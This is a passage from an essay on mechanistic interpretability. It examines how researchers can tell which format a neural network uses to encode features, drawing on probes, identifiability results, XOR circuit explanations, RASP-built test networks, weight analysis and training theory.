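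The rivals then need equal capacity. Kantamneni and Tegmark come closest to this, because they gave the polynomial and the principal components as many terms as the helix. The helix was at a slight disadvantage, since one of its nine terms, a sine of period 2, is zero for every whole number. But the researchers chose its periods after looking at the activations, which gave the helix a freedom that the polynomial didn't have. Testing on new inputs accounts for this freedom at least partly, which counting terms doesn't do.

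A random split of the data may not be a hard enough test. If a researcher trains a linear probe for colour only on positions with Black to move, colour and ownership coincide, so the probe should be almost perfect on new positions of the same kind. When White is to move, the probe will get nearly every disc wrong if the network stores ownership, but will still work if it stores colour. For numbers, the test could leave out whole groups of ten. For days of the week, a researcher could fit the circle to six days and predict where the seventh should lie, which a lookup table can't do.

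A fair comparison of layouts can still favour the wrong one, because the true layout may not be among those compared. The first Othello paper compared linear and non-linear probes for colour and correctly found that the non-linear one was better. The comparison left out a layout based on a different variable, and neither the probe's accuracy nor the successful edits revealed the omission.

A baseline that assumes no theory can help reveal that a proposed encoding leaves something out. On the tasks where the principal components outperform the helix, the helix misses something the model uses, because an equally small summary of the activation preserves more of the effect. Even for sums, the helix has only 86 per cent of the whole activation's effect, which also suggests that something is missing. In the small recurrent networks that turned out to use an onion code, both of the layouts the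 researchers first proposed failed outright. Such failures show that the list is incomplete but not what to add to it.

Systematic errors can suggest which variables to test. Levy and Geva hypothesized that Llama stores numbers as digits because its wrong answers tended to be off by multiples of 10 and 100, a pattern that a magnitude code with ordinary noise would not produce. The sums were below 1,000, so the model gave each answer as a single token and can't have made the errors by writing digits one at a time. The procedure for adding could still be responsible, because a lost carry also makes an answer wrong by 10 or 100. The comparison task is better evidence about the stored numbers, since it requires no carrying.

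This method needs a model that makes mistakes, and the Othello network makes very few. Garg found that its top move was illegal in 0.06 per cent of positions. After a player had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't record, the rate rose to 1.3 per cent. The network may therefore misidentify whose turn it is when the players stop alternating. But it needs that information whether it stores ownership or colour, so even this clear pattern of errors isn't evidence for either one.

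## What controls could identify a network's own format

### A claim that a result could refute

A researcher who wants to know which format a network uses first needs a claim that some result could refute. The definition that Lee and colleagues proposed, which ties each claim to one model, location, feature, distribution of inputs and tolerance for error, meets this need. In symbols, a feature f is linearly represented at a location if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

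average over D of error(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation there for the input x, D is the distribution of inputs and ε is the tolerance. They call this a claim about formation, because it concerns the step from input to activation. A claim about use concerns the step from activation to output. To state one, the researcher also specifies an intervention on the activation, and the claim is true if the output changes as it would if the feature had changed.

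Suppose a researcher claims that a language model encodes the hour of the day linearly. The full claim might cover layer 12 of one model, at the last token of the time, in sentences such as "The train leaves at 14:00", with all 24 hours equally common. The target is the hour from 0 to 23, and the probe's average squared error must be at most 1. If the model places the hours evenly round a circle, the best linear probe has an average squared error of 18.6, so the claim is false. A linear probe would be exact, and the claim true, if the target were instead the hour's two coordinates on a 24-hour clock face. To test whether the model uses those coordinates, the researcher could copy them from a sentence about 20:00 into the one about 14:00, then ask the model how many hours remain until midnight. If the model uses them, its answer should change from 10 to 4.

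A claim about a network's format should specify the distribution of inputs, because a different distribution can reverse the conclusion. Lee and colleagues give the example of GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

The definition gives no way to choose between two claims that are both true. A wide untrained network can meet the condition for formation, so researchers also need untrained-network baselines and measures such as reverse predictivity. The condition for use allows different interventions, such as adding a direction or swapping a rotated subspace, each of which assumes a layout.

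### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Some differences between layouts have no effect on what a network does. Suppose the next layer begins by computing Wh. If we replace the activation h with Rh, where R is an invertible matrix, and W with WR⁻¹, the product is still Wh. Every later step is then the same, so no test of the network's outputs can distinguish the two versions.

This works only if the earlier weights can produce Rh, and an elementwise non-linearity usually prevents that. Such a function acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The only changes that have the same effect before or after a ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying each one by a positive number. It therefore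 makes sense to ask what a single unit in the hidden layer of an MLP encodes.

A transformer also keeps a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. No elementwise function acts on this total directly. Each component multiplies it by a weight matrix and later adds its result, so adjusting the weights can usually undo a rotation of the whole stream. Adjusting them can't undo every invertible matrix, because most transformers rescale the vector to a standard length before each component uses it, and matrices other than rotations generally change that length. Some designs also subtract the average of the coordinates, which treats one direction differently from the rest.

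Rotations preserve distances and angles, so a circle stays a circle and a straight line stays straight, but they change which coordinates carry the information. If format depends on what the rest of the network responds to, two rotated copies of a residual stream have the same format, and there is no fact about which single coordinate stores a digit.

At the last layer, behaviour narrows the possibilities further. A language model gives each token a a vector u_a, and its predicted probabilities satisfy

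log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = h(x) · (u_a − u_b).

Suppose that two models with d-dimensional activations in the last layer give identical probabilities for every input. If d differences between token vectors are linearly independent in both models, each activation is the solution of d linear equations. The probabilities determine one side of these equations, so that side is the same for both models. One model's activation must then be an invertible linear function of the other's. If the days of the week form a circle in the last layer of one model, they form a circle or an ellipse, not a straight line, in the last layer of the other. Kutluozen and colleagues list this kind of identifiability, up to a linear map and a constant, among the formal conditions for recovering hidden factors. The argument requires exactly equal probabilities and doesn't extend to earlier layers, where two models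 could reach the same outputs through different computations.

Methods that use only samples, without any later computation, are more limited. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to recover the independent factors behind a set of images, such as position and colour, and give each factor its own coordinate. They proved that when two or more independent factors have a smooth enough distribution, infinitely many other sets of factors explain the data equally well. Changing one original factor changes every factor in each of these sets.

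In the simplest case, two independent factors each follow the standard bell curve. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow the same curve, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. The theorem also covers other distributions, including uniform ones.

A method without labels must therefore rely on a built-in preference, such as sparsity, and it finds the right factors only if the data happen to suit that preference. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that makes finding them possible. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

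They also note that the factors are recoverable if they are independent, don't follow a bell curve and combine linearly. Assuming a linear format can turn an unanswerable question into one with a unique answer. This makes the assumption convenient, but it isn't evidence that the format is linear.

A researcher who has the whole network can learn more than the theorem suggests, because the later layers provide evidence that samples alone lack. If the next layer applies a ReLU separately to each of the two original factors, the network uses the original pair in a way that it doesn't use their sum and difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes a more modest use of identifiability theory. Researchers can ask whether sparse autoencoders, linear probes and distributed alignment search converge on equivalent features, even without assuming that one set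 of features is the true one.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Access to the whole network doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

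They first looked for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own and found 85. For each, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that fit the units' activations, and found 536 on average and 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that pass every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 placements of the algorithms in total.

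A unit's activations can fit several readings. For example, if a unit computes x₁ + x₂ from two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an "or" gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and like an "and" gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of gate readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

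XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so it puts almost no constraint on explanations of a network that computes it. A language model's task is much richer, which should help, but the model is also much larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They found 3,209 valid subnetworks in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. They suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. They also take seriously the view that several explanations are acceptable if each can be used to predict and control the network.

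Some of these explanations may be the same one in different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study causal abstractions in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and setting a concept means setting its whole block. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such abstraction if and only if it re-encodes each block separately and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions.

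Their counterexample is a change that mixes blocks by replacing two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, with "x₁ XOR x₂" and x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying the second new variable into the first, so its effect depends on the current state. The two descriptions of the Othello network are related in the same way, since a disc's colour is its owner combined with whose turn it is. "Make this disc mine" is a simple edit in a network that stores ownership and turn, but in terms of colour and turn it means "give this disc the colour of whoever is moving". The two descriptions contain the same information but differ in which edits are simple, and an experiment could detect that difference.

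The theorem is less helpful for identifying the format inside a block, because it allows any invertible re-encoding there. This is why interchange interventions alone could not have revealed the curve for the days of the week.

Zaghw and colleagues assume that the blocks are known and that the abstraction is exact. They tested the idea on artificial data with small two-block autoencoders. Edits designed for one autoencoder had nearly the intended effect in four others, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The test excluded six more autoencoders because they had failed to reconstruct the data well enough. Finding the blocks in a real model remains an open problem.

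### Networks whose format somebody chose

One way around these difficulties is to test methods on networks whose workings are known in advance. For example, a programmer can write an algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and translate the program into the network's weights.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used RASP to test a method for deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm. The networks' task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task: four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built a transformer for each algorithm and used an existing technique to generate 100 variants of it, with different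 architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96 per cent accurate, so the algorithms could not be distinguished by accuracy.

Their method doesn't need to know what the algorithm is. For two networks, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Make a new version of A by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn A's activations into those of the new version, and how well one can turn them into B's.
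3. Record whether A is closer to its own new version than to B.
4. Do the same starting from B, and repeat with many new versions.

If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own versions only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if each network is always closer to its own versions.

Scores were high for pairs with the same algorithm and low for other pairs. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, while sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting algorithms. The method therefore detected degrees of similarity that Sun and Toneva had built in.

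They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task where the model has to work out who received something. Earlier studies had concluded that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is encouraging, but the reference answer is weaker here because it comes from earlier interpretations rather than a program. Two of the pairs from different families also scored unexpectedly high.

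The same approach could test claims about format directly. A researcher could build networks that pass on a number in the magnitude code, the digit code or the circle code, give them to colleagues without saying which code each one uses, and count how often each method identifies the right code. This would measure how often a method identifies a layout with high confidence when it isn't there, which is almost unknown at present.

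One objection is that such a benchmark contains only the formats that somebody thought of. Nobody would have included an onion code before Csordás and colleagues examined the gates of their recurrent networks. A method tuned to lines, digits and circles might have passed every test and then described those networks wrongly. Hand-built networks also tend to be tidier than trained ones, which may mix several formats and encode many features in the same dimensions.

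I think the sceptic is right about what passing a benchmark can show. Failing one is more informative, because a method that misreports a known format in a clean network can't be trusted in a messy one. Benchmarks could also include formats that the method's designers have never seen, and an option to answer "none of the above", since a method that never gives that answer can't discover anything new.

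### Reading the format from the weights

The later weights show what the network can respond to, and using them doesn't require a trained probe. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the second layer gives two units identical weights, so only the sum of their activations matters to the network, whatever a probe can extract from their difference.

The number codes show the limits of this kind of evidence. Suppose the output layer has to name the number n. It scores each candidate answer c by taking a weighted sum of the activation's components and adding a constant, then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Each row of the table describes weights with which the layer always picks the right answer.

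| Encoding | Weights for the answer c | Independent directions the weights use |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2c, with a constant of −c² | 1 |
| Circle of period 100 | cos(2πc/100) and sin(2πc/100) | 2 |
| Two one-hot digits | 1 for c's tens digit and 1 for its units digit | 19 |
| One coordinate per number | 1 for c, 0 for the rest | 100 |

For the magnitude code, the score is 2cn − c², which equals n² − (n − c)² and is highest when c = n. For the circle, it is cos(2π(n − c)/100). The rank of the weight matrix, which is its number of independent directions, doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the activations can't change it.

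The weights can also show that a layer ignores part of a layout. With the digit code, the output layer could instead compute 10 × tens + units and then use the scores for a magnitude, in which case its weights have rank 1. The activation still contains separate digits, but this output layer responds only to their combined value, so for this layer the format is a magnitude. Another layer could respond to the digits separately.

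Circles suit arithmetic that wraps around, such as addition modulo 100, where 60 + 70 = 30. Rotating the point for 60 by the angle for 70 gives the point for 30. A weight matrix that performs this rotation is good evidence that the network uses the circle to add, because the rotation would not correspond to addition if the numbers were encoded as unrelated directions.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to count the characters in the line itself. The counts lie along curves in activation space, and attention heads twist these curves to compute how close the line is to its end.

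A simplified version with circles shows what a twist can do. Put the character count c and the line width w on circles of period 200, and let a head's weight matrix turn the count by k steps before comparing the two. The head's score is then

cos(2π(w − c − k)/200),

which is highest when exactly k characters remain. If k is 10 and the line holds 80 characters, the head responds most strongly after the 70th. The value of k is there in the weights, and no probe had to learn it. A researcher who described the count as a list of separate features could still fit the activations, but would have no explanation for why the matrix is a rotation.

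T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking set-up with open models. Sparse autoencoder latents recovered fine detail about position, and some were each most active around one position and less active on either side. Automatically generated labels often did not describe what these latents do in counting. These labels describe the text that activates a latent, but its role depends on what later components do with it.

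Weight-level evidence is thus available for large models, at least for one well-defined behaviour. Extending it to a whole model is harder because many heads and MLPs use each activation, and a matrix that twists the character-count curve also acts on every other feature that shares those directions. Researchers outside the company that owns a closed model can't inspect its weights at all. The method also still relies on assumptions about format, because researchers have to find the curve in the activations before they can study what a matrix does to it, and finding it usually takes either character counts as labels or a sparse autoencoder.

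### Predicting the format from training

A third kind of evidence comes from theory. If the training data and the learning rule imply a certain format, researchers can predict it before fitting a probe, and the probe's results could then contradict the prediction.

Yang, Saxe and Latham derive one such prediction exactly in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026). They consider two binary concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction for shape among red objects. Doing the same for blue objects gives a second direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how consistently the network encodes shape. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

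This alignment determines how well a probe transfers. On their approximation, if a probe trained on red objects would misclassify about 2 per cent of blue ones at an alignment of 1, it would misclassify about 16 per cent at 0.5 and do no better than chance at 0.

For a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions, they solve the equations of training and find that the alignment ends at

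(1 − √(ν_in ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_target)).

Here ν measures how much the vectors vary with the combination of shape and colour, relative to how much they vary with shape alone. It has one value for the inputs and one for the targets the network learns to produce. If ν is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.04 for the targets, the inputs have an alignment of 0.60, the targets have 0.92, and the network's final alignment is 0.82. With nine hidden layers, it would be 0.91, because depth brings the last layer closer to the targets. If the targets are plain labels for shape and colour, ν_target is 0 and the final alignment is perfect whatever the inputs are.

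In the usual case, where shape is the stronger signal, a network that starts with very small weights can reach near-perfect alignment and stay there for a long time before the alignment drifts down to its final value. Two researchers who study the same network at different stages of training might therefore disagree about whether a feature has a single direction.

With ReLUs, the inputs matter more and the targets less than in a linear network, so even plain labels no longer guarantee perfect alignment. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, applying a ReLU or the error function (an S-shaped curve) never strengthens a positive alignment and generally weakens it.

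Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that break most of the theory's assumptions. As predicted, alignment in small image-recognition networks increased with depth and peaked lower when the initial weights were larger. In large pretrained models, they removed the non-linear function from the MLP just before the activations they measured. In DINOv3, alignment for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B, they tested 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. Alignment rose for all 18, and probes transferred at least as well for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

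These experiments support the claim about non-linear functions, but they provide only limited evidence about format. Removing a function produces activations that the original model never computes, so a direction that works better in those activations is a more useful tool but not necessarily the model's own code. The exact solutions also cover only two binary concepts and one property of their layout, and they don't predict when a network will learn a circle or an onion code.

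Applied loosely, the theory accounts for the Othello result. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which to the opponent. This rule is the same for both players, so the targets favour a direction for ownership that stays the same from turn to turn. The direction for colour should then reverse whenever the turn changes, so a linear probe for colour would fail. But this explanation came after the result, and a prediction made beforehand would have been much stronger evidence.

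Lee and colleagues describe proofs that the usual training objective for language models promotes linear structure, but point out that these proofs apply only to the last layer. Nobody has explained why experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers instead, or why most of the non-linear layouts in Lee and colleagues' survey came from the last layer.

A regularity in the training data may be more useful for now. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B encode a relation linearly if the two things it links often occur together in the training text. For example, a linear map takes a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. Where the training text is public, anyone can count how often such pairs occur together and predict which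 relations should be linear before fitting a probe.
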